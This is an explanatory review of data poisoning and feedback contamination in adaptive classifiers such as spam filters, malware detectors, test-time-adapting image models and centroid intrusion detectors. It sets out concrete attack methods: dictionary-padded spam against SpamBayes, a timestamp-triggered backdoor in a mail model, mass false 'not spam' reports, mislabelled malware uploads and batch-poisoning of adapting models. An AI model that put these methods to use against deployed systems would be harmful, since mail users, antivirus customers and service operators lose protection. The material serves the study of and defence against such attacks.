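# Data poisoning and feedback contamination in deployed adaptive classifiers

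## What an adaptive classifier is and how bad data gets into it

A classifier is a program that sorts incoming items into classes. A spam filter sorts mail into wanted and unwanted, a fraud monitor sorts card payments, an intrusion detector sorts network traffic, and a clinical alarm sorts a patient's readings by whether a nurse is needed. Many of these systems are adaptive classifiers, which keep changing their model, decision threshold or reference data after deployment, using data they receive in operation. Bad data can enter in two broad ways, which can occur together. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately plants misleading items. In feedback contamination, the classifier's own mistakes enter its training data and cause further mistakes. The damage may level off at a few per cent of the data or grow until the classifier no longer works, and operators would like to know in advance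 which will happen.

### Why deployed classifiers keep learning

A filter that never changed would be easier to secure, but it would go out of date because spammers adjust to whatever it catches. Cormack's systematic review *Email Spam Filtering* (2008) describes the problem as circular, because spam works if it evades filters and a filter works if it recognises spam.

Data also change without an adversary. Sensor readings in an industrial plant shift slowly as the plant's operation changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that operators often retrain their attack detectors on fresh operating data for this reason. A detector that isn't updated can raise more false alarms. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026)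 studied detectors that flag inputs unlike their training data. With thresholds set once, on training data, to flag 10% of ordinary items, the detectors flagged 19.4% of the ordinary items they later received.

Learning in operation can also improve accuracy. In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh ran two email streams through a personal filter trained only on user feedback and through three industry-leading global filters that used no feedback. The personal filter did substantially better. They then trained personal filters on a global filter's verdicts instead, and these still beat that global filter, though by a somewhat smaller factor. Such verdicts closely resemble pseudo-labels, which a model assigns itself and then trains on. So machine-made labels do not always make a classifier worse, and any explanation of how they do harm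 must also account for the cases where they help.

### One turn of the cycle

A mail filter might store 1,000 messages believed to be legitimate. It scores each new message by its resemblance to the stored ones. If the score is high enough, the filter delivers the message. Otherwise, it moves the message to the spam folder.

The message may then receive a label, though many items never get one. A recipient may report it as spam or move it out of the spam folder. *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009) calls this feedback vital to the filters of large open mail services, but notes that most users provide very little of it. In other domains, the label comes from an investigator or from the outcome, as when a cardholder disputes a payment weeks later.

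An admission rule decides which items enter the store and with what label. Each week, this filter replaces 50 randomly chosen messages in the store with 50 random messages that it delivered and nobody reported. It then scores the following week's mail against the altered store, which changes how it classifies some messages near the threshold.

A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter sends to the spam folder, and a false negative is a spam message that it delivers to the inbox. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive in a week and 4,000 of them are spam. If the filter flags 30 of the 6,000 legitimate messages, its false positive rate is 0.5%. If it delivers 120 of the 4,000 spam messages, its false negative rate is 3%. Inboxes then receive 5,970 legitimate messages and 120 spam messages, so about 2% of delivered mail is spam. If nobody reports the spam, the 50 messages that enter the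 store will include one spam message on average.

That message has a 95% chance of surviving each week's replacement, so it stays in the store for about 20 weeks on average, and the filter treats it as an example of good mail throughout. If one spam message enters each week and 5% of those in the store are removed, their number rises towards 20 and levels off there, because the weekly loss then equals the weekly gain.

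This calculation assumes that the error rates stay constant. If the stored spam makes the filter more lenient towards similar spam, more of it reaches the inbox and then the store, and this feedback loop can raise the count well above 20.

### Stream rate and impurity

Two percentages in the example are easy to confuse. The stream rate, written π, is the share of incoming items that belong to the unwanted or unusual class, here 40%. Impurity, written ρ, is the share of the store that the system admitted wrongly, here 2% once the count has levelled off. The field's terminology adds to the confusion, since Balachandran calls π the "contamination rate". "Contamination" is a better word for wrong items or wrong labels in the training data, whatever their cause.

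In the mail filter, the two percentages rise and fall together. If spam drops from 40% to 10% of incoming mail and the error rates stay the same, 30 of the 8,985 messages the filter delivers are spam, or about 0.3%, and one spam message enters the store roughly every six weeks.

Some detectors store examples of the unusual class and compare new items with them. Ordinary items contaminate such a store, and the contamination can get worse as the unusual class becomes rarer in the stream. Suppose a provider keeps a store of fraudulent messages and adds the 50 that look most fraudulent from every 1,000 incoming messages. If 10% of incoming messages are fraudulent, there are 100 frauds to choose from, and a perfect ranking would fill all 50 places with frauds. If only 1% are fraudulent, there are just 10, so the other 40 messages added are ordinary, and 80% of the additions are wrong even with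 a perfect ranking.

Balachandran found this pattern in experiments that covered 96 settings with image, text and document data. The detector admitted a fixed fraction of each batch to its store of outliers, and the store was most impure when outliers were rarest in the stream. When outliers made up 1% of the stream and arrived in bursts, the store was typically at least 90% ordinary items within a few batches. Bursts leave long stretches with no outliers, during which every item admitted is a mistake. Rare outliers arriving in clusters are common in production monitoring, so a low rate of attack or fraud does not necessarily mean the classifier is safe.

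Less contamination in the training data does not always mean better detection. In *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, Chae, Wang and Qin (2026) varied how much of an image detector's training data they retained, and the least contaminated set did not give the best detection.

### Noise, systematic error, poisoning and drift

The operator of the mail filter may notice that the messages it let through recently look different from older ones, and that complaints are rising. This could have at least four causes, which require different responses.

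Random label noise is the most ordinary source of bad data. People press the wrong button, or report a message they have not read. Cormack and Kołcz, in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, found that labels from user feedback or third-party adjudication contain more errors than the best filters make, including filters trained on labels from the same source. A filter can be more accurate than its training labels because random errors are scattered. If one label in twenty is wrong at random, about one in twenty near-identical newsletters will be mislabeled, and the other nineteen will outweigh it. But *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (2008) showed that noisy feedback can harm filtering methods that are nearly perfect when the labels are accurate. It also counts feedback that users falsify maliciously as noise, so "noise" in the spam literature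 sometimes includes deliberate attacks.

Systematic label error falls repeatedly on the same kind of item, so more data of the same sort reinforces it. A well-known example in email is gray mail, messages that some recipients want and others consider spam, such as a shop's promotions. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) examined these messages in a large body of real email and concluded that even an optimal filter will perform unsatisfactorily on them unless it takes each user's preferences into account. The users who disagree are not mistaken, because no single label is correct for all of them. A store shared by all users will therefore be wrong for some of them whichever label the admission rule accepts.

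Poisoning is deliberate contamination by an attacker. In the store it may look identical to systematic error, because both concentrate on particular kinds of item, but the attacker chooses which kinds and can change them once the defender reacts. Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data, and they name two restricted forms. In label flipping, the attacker can change only the labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can shape the items but not control their labels, as when someone submits files to a malware-sharing service and antivirus products label them.

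Drift is a genuine change over time in the data a classifier receives. For example, a bank redesigns its notices and sends them from a new address. The new messages are legitimate and their labels are correct, but the store is out of date. Many learning methods assume that training data and future data come from the same distribution. Drift breaks that assumption without anyone intending it, and an attacker with some control of the data can break it deliberately.

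The filter should quickly admit unfamiliar messages that come from drift but refuse those that come from poisoning. Balachandran proves that unlabelled data cannot always show which case applies. The proof compares a stream in which ordinary items have drifted with one in which they have not, but outliers have arrived that are distributed exactly like the rarest ordinary items. The two streams are statistically identical, so any procedure without labels must treat them the same way. This is a worst case, and most outliers do not match ordinary items so closely. The operator with the puzzling store still needs labels, though, and Cormack and Kołcz found that adjudicators make mistakes too.

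### Poisoning and evasion

An attacker can also disguise the item and leave the classifier unchanged, which is called evasion. A spammer who misspells telltale words is trying to get that message past the current filter and doesn't care what the filter learns. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes "causative" attacks such as poisoning, which alter what the classifier learns, from "exploratory" attacks such as evasion, which exploit errors it already makes.

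One of their examples is a simple case of poisoning. A spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends harmless messages that read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two texts are nearly identical to a filter that looks only at single words and ignores their order. If the filter learns that the harmless version is legitimate, it will later let the pitch through. For the attack to work, the filter must retrain on the harmless messages before the campaign begins. The attack is also harder with words that the filter already associates strongly with spam, such as "Viagra".

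A spammer who only wants to get a message delivered can also contaminate an adaptive classifier's training data unintentionally. If the message evades the mail filter and nobody reports it, it joins the pool from which the admission rule selects training examples.

### Attacks that let bad items through and attacks that block good ones

Security researchers also sort attacks by the kind of failure the attacker wants, which Barreno and colleagues tie to the two error types. An integrity attack uses false negatives to get hostile items, such as viruses, past the classifier. An availability attack usually uses false positives, so that the classifier shuts out legitimate items. An unscrupulous merchant, for example, might use one to block traffic to a competitor's web shop. Either kind of attack may target one particular item or a broad class of them.

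The watch messages were an integrity attack by poisoning. An attacker can mount an availability attack by sending spam padded with words common in legitimate mail. A filter that trains on these messages learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail. The padded messages are correctly labelled as spam, so a defender who audited the training data for mislabelled messages would find none.

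NIST uses "integrity" and "availability" more broadly. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as an attack that forces a system to perform against its intended objectives and produce the outputs the attacker wants, whichever type of error that involves. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system's outputs or functions. They also count poisoning that degrades a model's performance overall as an availability attack. A 2008 attack on spam filters, which used the padding method and raised false positives, is an availability attack under both definitions. In the attack on industrial detectors, an attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is retraining, so that real attacks later go unnoticed. Barreno and colleagues would class this as an integrity attack because it causes false negatives, but the NIST taxonomy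 lists it under availability poisoning.

NIST (2026) is revising the official vocabulary and released a draft of the next edition on November 9, 2026, with comments open until December 18. The draft concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, which take actions as well as make predictions, and it uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI". Until the wording is settled, it is safest to name the error, such as spam delivered or good mail blocked, when using the terms "integrity" and "availability".

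## How attackers get data admitted

Most attackers cannot edit a classifier's store directly, so they have to send something that the admission rule will accept. What they can send varies between systems. A spammer chooses the words of an email but usually not its label. Someone who controls many mail accounts can also supply labels, by clicking "not spam". Some newer systems learn from unlabelled inputs, so an attacker only needs to be one of their users.

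### Writing the message but not the label

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack that blocked legitimate mail by padding spam with ordinary words. The attack targeted SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time.

The attack requires only what they call the contamination assumption, that the attacker can send email on which the victim will later train. They also restricted the attacker to writing the body of a message, not its headers, which record details such as its sender and route. Every attack message entered the training data labelled as spam. This limits what the attacker can do, but it is realistic because the messages are spam and even a careful user would label them that way.

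SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0, for words found only in legitimate mail, and 1, for words found only in spam. If a word appears in a share *h* of the legitimate training messages and a share *s* of the spam, its raw score is *s*/(*s* + *h*). The filter pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a neutral value. It then combines the scores furthest from neutral, at most 150 of them, into one score for the message. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 counts as legitimate, one above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything in between is "unsure". If the mail program files unsure messages in a separate folder, marking a legitimate message unsure is nearly as bad for the user as a false positive.

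Suppose the training set holds 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "orchard" appears in ten of the legitimate messages and none of the spam. Its raw score is 0. An attacker then gets 101 messages, each containing a whole dictionary, added to the spam. "Orchard" now appears in about 2% of spam and still only 0.2% of legitimate mail, so its score rises to 0.91. The score of a more common word, found in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages before the attack, rises much less, from 0.09 to 0.23. The attack therefore most affects the scores of less common words that had marked a message as legitimate.

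Adding a word to the attack does not change the score of any other word, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues tested one attack containing an English dictionary of 98,568 words and another containing the 90,000 most frequent words in posts to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the email of the energy company Enron. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary version did less damage because it lacked common slang and misspellings. Neither had much effect on how the filter classified spam, but a user who keeps losing legitimate mail may switch the filter off and receive all the spam.

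The attack was larger than 1% sounds, because each attack message was very long. When attack messages made up 2% of the training set, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. An operator who checked message sizes would have spotted it. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adjust the messages to pass such a check, but did not test this.

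An attacker who knows more about the target email can send fewer messages. In a focused attack, for example, a company bidding for a contract might send the customer spam containing the names of its competitors and their products and employees, so that the filter blocks the competing bids. In an experiment with an inbox of 5,000 messages and 20 target emails, 300 attack messages changed the classification of 60% of the targets when the attacker had guessed only 30% of their words. With so few targets, the percentage is rough. Testing each training message and rejecting those that reduce accuracy stopped the dictionary attacks but not the focused attack, because the email it harms has not yet arrived when the tests are run.

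### The dispute over Bayesian poisoning

SpamBayes is a "Bayesian" filter, which uses word counts to estimate how likely a message is to be spam. Software companies were already arguing about whether spammers could poison such filters when Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the evidence in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* Postini and Cloudmark, whose products were not Bayesian, claimed that poisoning worked, while Process Software and the programmer Paul Graham, whose filters were Bayesian, claimed that it did not. Graham-Cumming also had an interest in the answer, as part of the project behind POPFile, another Bayesian filter.

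The parties also used one word for two kinds of attack. Much of the argument was about evasion, which here meant adding innocent words to a spam message so that the same message would get through. Graham answered that the most innocent words are the names of a person's friends and the terms used in that person's work, which a spammer cannot know. This is a good reason to doubt that evasion would work, but a weaker answer to Postini's other claim, that users who correct the filter by reporting padded spam will teach it to block good mail. A spammer can cause false positives without knowing which words are most innocent, simply by including a great many words.

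Published tests did not settle whether padding spam with extra words gets it past a filter, partly because they used different filters and different mail. Wittel and Wu found in 2004 that adding 100 random words got spam past SpamBayes but not past another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that the test messages had minimal headers, and most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers. When Graham-Cumming tested random words on POPFile, only 0.04% of the padded spam got through. Lowd and Meek reported in 2005 that carefully chosen words worked, but that retraining the filter defeated the attack even when the new training data contained the padded spam.

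The evidence on false positives was more limited, and it supported the pessimistic view. Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam used for training and testing. The filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

Graham-Cumming then tried a new attack on a filter that trained on its own verdicts, a form of pseudo-labelling. Each attack message contained one made-up eight-letter word. Thousands of these words enlarged the filter's record of spam, which reduced the weight of every real spam word. It took 341,700 attack messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, or more than 3,000 for each one delivered. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

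That was a fair reading of the evidence on getting spam delivered, but it was too optimistic about attacks that block good mail, as the SpamBayes experiment showed two years later with 101 messages. Neither work established that spammers had poisoned filters in practice. Process Software reported that padded spam was very common, but all the measured effects came from tests.

### Letting another system apply the label

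Many filters now take their training labels from other software, so a sender can influence a message's label by working out how that software will react. Kaspersky, a cybersecurity company, tried this on its own mail filter and described the results in *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* on its research site, Securelist. The target was DeepQuarantine, a neural network that reads technical headers and holds back suspicious messages for a second scan. It trains on headers labelled with the verdicts of Kaspersky's wider anti-spam system.

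The simulated attacker wanted DeepQuarantine to quarantine a rival company's mail, and planned to send messages with headers like the rival's and obvious spam in the body. The anti-spam system would correctly label these messages as spam, but DeepQuarantine would learn only to associate headers like the rival's with that label.

The attack worked once poisoned messages exceeded about 5% of the training data. For a model trained on 100 million emails, that is more than 5 million messages, which Kaspersky thought its monitoring would probably detect. The researchers then added a marker to the poisoned headers, a timestamp matching the day of the model's release. With the marker, poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough to make the model treat the rival's mail as suspicious on that day. A hidden response that appears only when a marker is present is called a backdoor. Larger amounts of poison also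 led the model to quarantine more mail from other companies whose headers began with a timestamp.

Kaspersky's usual accuracy measures hardly changed in any of these tests, so the poisoned models could have been approved for release. One likely reason is that the researchers added the same share of poisoned messages, with the same labels, to the test data. A model that had learned from the poisoned messages would be scored as correct on them. The same would happen in operation if training and test data came from the same contaminated source.

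Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, corrupted a rapidly retrained classifier of harmful requests through about 1% of its training data.

### Supplying false labels

Most users of a mail service report very little, so an organised group can supply much of the feedback on a particular kind of message. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account from inside Google, Bursztein (2018) reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to exploit this by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Gmail saw at least four such large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

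This is good evidence that attackers try to poison large commercial filters, but not that they succeed. Bursztein doesn't say how many false reports entered the training data or how much extra spam reached inboxes. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so skewing one part might not have changed what users received.

False reports can also target good content. Bursztein calls this "feedback weaponization" and cites 4chan users who gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to push it down the app store rankings. Such ratings contaminate a classifier only if it learns from them.

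### Malware samples with misleading labels

Antivirus companies receive far more files than their analysts can examine, so they automate much of the work and share samples with one another. Many also use VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with more than 70 antivirus products and keeps a copy. People who build malware classifiers often label a file malicious if enough of those products flag it. An attacker who can get enough products to flag a harmless file can therefore put a wrong label into many training sets.

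Microsoft suffered the best-documented harm from an attack on this kind of automation. On 7 March 2013, its antivirus software began to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility as malware. Jia and Batchelder, who worked at Microsoft, reported in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that the company corrected them within eight hours. Microsoft's investigation found that someone had poisoned its automated systems the day before the errors began. These systems turned incoming samples into detections and may not strictly have been learned classifiers, but the attacker exploited the same weakness, automatic trust in submitted data.

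*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) described thousands of crafted files and suspicious reports arriving every month. Some of them exploited how antivirus companies share samples.

Who was behind such attacks is less clear. Two former Kaspersky employees alleged in 2015 that the company had secretly tricked rivals, including Microsoft, into flagging clean files, according to a Reuters story that Lincoln Daily News reprinted. Both spoke anonymously, and Kaspersky strongly denied the allegation.

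A later case involved VirusTotal itself. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed a burst of uploads that appeared to belong to one ransomware family and all had the same compile time. Someone had used a tool that rewrites program code to produce many variants of a single original. Some variants could not run, yet antivirus products still assigned them to the ransomware family. The researchers believed this was an attempt to poison detection models. They observed the misleading labels but did not measure a fall in any model's accuracy.

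*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the whole chain, though partly in simulation. The researchers took harmless Android apps and added a small file that antivirus products recognise as malicious but that does nothing inside the app. They uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, with a note that they were for research. Every app was flagged, on average by 13 of the 62 available antivirus products. As a control, the researchers submitted 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and repacked without adding the file, and no product flagged any of them. VirusTotal later deleted the 160 apps at the researchers' request.

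To avoid contaminating public data any further, Lan and colleagues simulated the effect on classifiers. They added altered copies of TikTok, labelled as malware, to a training set of about 33,000 apps and then checked how the classifier treated the real TikTok. Results depended on how strict the classifier was:

| Allowed false positive rate | Runs in which five altered copies got TikTok flagged |
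|---|---|
| 1% | 80% to 100%, depending on the classifier |
| 0.1% | 0% for two classifiers, 60% to 90% for the other three |

Five copies amount to 0.015% of the training data, and at the 1% setting the classifiers' overall detection of malware hardly changed. An operator who tracked only overall accuracy would have little reason to suspect an attack. But the altered copies existed only as lists of features, so the experiment does not show that five real uploads would have the same effect. Real uploads would first have to reach the training set and keep their false labels.

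Attacks on general performance needed more data and had uneven results. When Lan and colleagues mislabelled 328 harmless apps, about 1% of the training set, the share of malware that a neural network detected at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 55% to 43%. For the most accurate classifier, it fell only from 85% to 84%. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) also poisoned malware classifiers, and they released nearly 78,000 disguised malware files with their VirusTotal classifications.

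### Poisoning a model that learns without labels

Image classifiers trained on clean pictures often do badly on blurred or noisy ones. Test-time adaptation tries to fix this after deployment by adjusting the model to the inputs it is classifying. A service might collect 200 images from different users, update the model on all of them without labels, and then return its predictions. The batch acts as a short-lived data store. The simplest systems admit every image, while others exclude those the model classifies with low confidence.

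Many of these methods work through batch normalisation. The network computes a number for each of many features of an image, and batch normalisation rescales those numbers by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. An image's rescaled values therefore depend on the other images in the batch. Some methods also adjust the network's settings to make its predictions more confident, which helps when the most likely answer is correct but strengthens the error when it is wrong.

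Suppose one feature helps to identify stop signs. Across honest users' images it has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and a victim's picture of a stop sign has a value of 13, which is rescaled to (13 − 10)/2 = 1.5. If an attacker contributes 20 of the 200 images, with a mean of 16 and the same spread, the batch mean rises to 10.6 and the standard deviation to about 2.7, so the victim's rescaled value drops to 0.9. If the attacker contributes half the batch, the mean becomes 13 and the victim's rescaled value falls to zero. The feature then no longer distinguishes the victim's picture from the rest, even though the attacker never altered that picture. A real attack makes small changes to many features at once.

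Earlier attacks on these systems either reduced overall accuracy or pushed a whole class, such as every stop sign, towards a wrong answer. An operator without labels cannot measure accuracy directly, but may notice that one answer has become suspiciously common. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) introduces an attack that avoids this signal by affecting only images with a chosen marker, such as a patch the attacker stuck on an object before the victim photographed it. The attacker sends slightly altered images to the same service. After the model adapts to the batch, it gives the marked images the attacker's chosen label and classifies the others much as before.

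The attacker in this scenario cannot see other users' images and does not know which adaptation method the service uses, but has a copy of the original model, which could happen if the developer released it publicly. Nguyen and Nguyen tested five adaptation methods on three standard sets of artificially degraded images. When the attacker supplied half of each batch, 67% to 97% of marked images received the attacker's chosen label, depending on the method, the images and the marker. Without the attack, fewer than 4% did.

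Supplying half of every batch is hard on a busy service, and the attacker's images must also land in the same batch as the victim's. The attack still worked with a smaller share, but less often. The average success rate was about 60% when the attacker's share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when it was usually close to 10%. Leaving out low-confidence images did not help, because the model assigned higher confidence to the attacker's images than to honest ones.

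Poisoning can also affect people who never share a batch with the attacker. In federated learning, each device trains its own copy of a model, and a central server combines the changes into a shared version. In *FedPoisonTTP*, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) simulated ten of these devices, which also adapted to incoming images. Five were hostile, with half the images in their batches poisoned. With a common adaptation method called Tent, the honest devices' accuracy fell from 81% to 78% on images from ten classes and from 68% to 55% on images from a hundred classes. When the devices did not share their changes, the honest devices lost only about one percentage point on the hundred-class images, so most of the damage came through the shared model.

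Overall accuracy under attack was lower with smaller batches. On the hundred-class images, it was 63% with batches of 200 and 47% with batches of 10. Iftee and colleagues attribute this to each poisoned image having more influence in a small batch. But the poisoned share was the same at every size, and small batches give unreliable means and standard deviations even without an attacker, so poisoning may explain only part of the drop.

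A model that never adapted scored about 57% on the ten-class images, so the honest devices were still much better off adapting, even under attack. On the hundred-class images it scored 53%, and the attack removed most of the benefit of adapting with Tent. With CoTTA, which updates more of the model than Tent does, the honest devices fell to 51% and would have done better not to adapt.

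## How much data an attacker needs

The attacks described so far vary widely in size. Five altered copies of an app were enough for one of them, another took 5% of a mail filter's training data, and a third took half of every batch. An attacker's chances might depend on the number of poisoned items, their share of the traffic or how quickly they arrive. A busy service is hard to poison if attackers need a certain share, because they have to keep pace with its honest users, but it is no safer than a quiet one if they need only a certain number.

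### A detector that an attacker can drag

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how much data an attacker needs against a simple detector of a kind that several intrusion detection systems have used. The detector treats each incoming item, such as a request to a web server, as a point in space. It starts with a store of *n* points from normal traffic and computes their average, the centre. Items within a distance *r* of the centre count as normal, and anything further away raises an alarm. Items that pass this test also enter the store and shift the centre.

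The attacker's exploit, a request that would take over the server, lies outside the radius. The attacker cannot edit the store but can send other requests to move the centre towards the exploit. The detector rejects any request beyond the radius, and a request close to the centre barely moves the average, so the best choice is a point exactly *r* from the current centre, in the direction of the exploit. Once the centre has moved, the attacker sends the next point at the new edge.

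The attacker's progress, *D*, is the distance the centre has moved towards the exploit, in units of *r*. An exploit that starts 1.2*r* from the centre gets through when *D* reaches 0.2. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the stored data. This assumption is cautious but not absurd, since someone who eavesdrops on the same traffic could estimate the centre closely.

### Three limits on the attacker's progress

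Suppose that the detector never discards anything and the attacker sends everything that arrives. The first attack point joins *n* others, so it moves the average 1/(*n* + 1) of the way towards itself. As the point is *r* away, *D* rises by 1/(*n* + 1). The next point adds 1/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* attack points:

*D* = 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*) ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

Each attack point moves the centre less than the one before because the store keeps growing. Rearranging the formula shows that the attacker needs at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) points. With *n* = 1,000, that is about 19,100 points for *D* = 3 and 402,000 for *D* = 6. The growing store also slows the detector's response to real drift in normal traffic. Once the store holds 20,000 items, a new item moves the centre by only 1/20,000 of the distance between them.

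A detector that keeps a fixed window of *n* points discards one for each it admits. In the simplest version, it removes one point's worth of the current average. Every attack point then moves the centre by *r*/*n*, however many came before, so *D* = *i*/*n*, and reaching *D* = 3 with *n* = 1,000 takes 3,000 points. Discarding a random point gives the same result on average. Kloft and Laskov also tested discarding the stored point closest to the new one, which preserves variety, and found that the centre still moved at a steady rate, faster when the data had more dimensions.

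Real attackers usually share the stream with honest users. Let ν be the share of incoming items that the attacker sends. An attack point raises *D* by 1/*n*. Honest points are centred on the original average, so each one pulls the centre back by *D*/*n* on average. The expected change per item is therefore:

ν/*n* − (1 − ν)*D*/*n*

The backward pull grows with *D* until it cancels the attacker's push at *D* = ν/(1 − ν). The expected displacement approaches this value but never exceeds it, so an attacker who needs a displacement of *D* needs a share ν of at least *D*/(1 + *D*).

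An attacker with 5% of the traffic can expect to move the centre by at most 0.053 of a radius, however long the attack lasts. With a window of 1,000, *D* comes within 1% of that limit after about 4,850 items, roughly 240 of them from the attacker. The attacker's later items do little more than hold the centre in place.

| Attacker's situation | Limit on *D* | Cost of *D* = 3 when *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
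| Sends everything, and the detector never discards | ln(1 + *i*/*n*) | About 19,100 points |
| Sends everything, and the detector keeps *n* points | *i*/*n* | 3,000 points |
| Sends a share ν, and the detector keeps *n* points | ν/(1 − ν) on average | At least 75% of the traffic |

The limit in the last row applies to the average. In any one attack, random variation in honest traffic moves the centre above and below it. Kloft and Laskov prove that the standard deviation of this variation is at most 0.024 for a window of 1,000 and a 5% share. A patient attacker could therefore wait for the centre to move past the limit, though this happens less often with larger windows.

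### Adding a limit on false alarms

The 75% figure assumes, unrealistically, that the detector admits every honest item no matter how far the centre has moved. In practice, honest items start to fall outside the radius as the centre moves. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back. Once *D* passes 2, the detector rejects every honest item, and nothing pulls the centre back. An attacker with less than 75% of the traffic might therefore be able to push *D* to 3.

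Kloft and Laskov close this gap with a limit on the false positive rate, written α. If the rate exceeds α, the detector stops learning and goes back to a safe earlier state. As long as the rate stays below α, the attacker gains in only two ways. At most a fraction α of honest items stop pulling the centre back. The rejected items also tend to lie on the side away from the exploit, so the honest items that remain lean slightly towards it. Allowing for both effects, the expected displacement is at most:

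(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 5% of the traffic, a limit of α = 0.5% raises the bound only from 0.053 to 0.058, while a limit of α = 2.5% raises it to 0.080.

If the limit α is too low, ordinary fluctuations in the false positive rate keep switching learning off, and if it is too high, the attack goes unnoticed. To choose α, Kloft and Laskov started with a detector whose false positive rate was 0.1%, attacked it with different shares of traffic and recorded how high the rate climbed. They settled on 0.5%. They suggest holding incoming data back, for example for 24 hours, so that the operator can measure the rate before the detector learns from the data. This requires some way of telling false alarms from real ones. An attacker who only wants to stop the detector from adapting can also do so easily by pushing the false positive rate above the limit.

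### Tests on web traffic

According to the expanded journal version (Kloft and Laskov, 2012), the researchers recorded ten days of web requests at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany and drew 2,950 of the 145,069 requests at random. For the attacks, they took 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for security testing. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained.

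An attacker who controlled all the incoming data could get an exploit accepted by replacing between 2% and 35% of the requests in a 250-request window, or roughly 5 to 90 requests.

Section 7.6 of the 2010 paper gives the critical traffic shares for attackers whose data is mixed with other traffic. Kloft and Laskov measured how far each of 20 exploits lay outside the radius and used that distance, *D*, to calculate the critical share as *D*/(1 + *D*). The distances ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 of a radius, so the critical shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Fifteen of the exploits required more than 13%. The paper's text gives the range as 5% to 20%, but none of the listed exploits needed more than 15.2%.

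The formula supplied those shares, so they are predictions and not observed results. The researchers then simulated attacks with two of the exploits, the one closest to normal traffic and one of those furthest from it:

| Exploit | Predicted critical share | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The match was close even though the data did not strictly meet all the formula's assumptions. But the honest requests came from the same recording as the original store, so the tests involved little drift.

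### What the guarantee depends on

The proof requires a store that starts clean and a radius that never changes. Honest items must arrive independently from a fixed distribution that is centred on the original average and symmetrical along the direction of the attack. The attacker's share must also stay constant.

The proof also assumes a stronger attacker than a real one. The attacker can place a point anywhere, whereas a real request has to be a valid sequence of bytes. Kloft and Laskov had to build their attack requests by joining pieces of normal ones, which made them long and conspicuous. The bound also holds for an attacker who watches the centre and adjusts every point to its latest position.

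Drift in honest traffic weakens the guarantee. If that traffic moves a distance *m* towards the exploit, in units of *r*, the same balance of forces gives a limit of *m* + ν/(1 − ν). After a drift of 0.1, an attacker who previously needed 15.2% of the traffic needs only 7.3%.

Uneven traffic can matter even more. Suppose a site's window holds 1,000 requests. The site receives 1,000 honest requests an hour by day, but only 50 an hour for six hours each night. An attacker who sends 50 an hour overnight contributes 300 requests, or 1.6% of the day's traffic. But half of the night's requests come from the attacker, and the expected *D* reaches 0.26 by morning. Every exploit in the experiments needed less than 0.18. A false-alarm limit of 0.5% might not help, because it amounts to one or two alarms among the night's 300 honest requests.

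A daily average can hide a burst of poisoned data that replaces much of the stored data. A defender who relies on a safe share of poisoned data therefore has to measure that share over the time the store takes to turn over.

### A limit for every learning method

The bounds on *D* concern one detector and one kind of attack. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved a limit that applies to every learning method. In their model, a learner receives labelled examples and must find a rule that separates two classes. Each example has a fixed probability of coming from an adversary, who may supply anything, knows the learner's internal state and has unlimited computing power.

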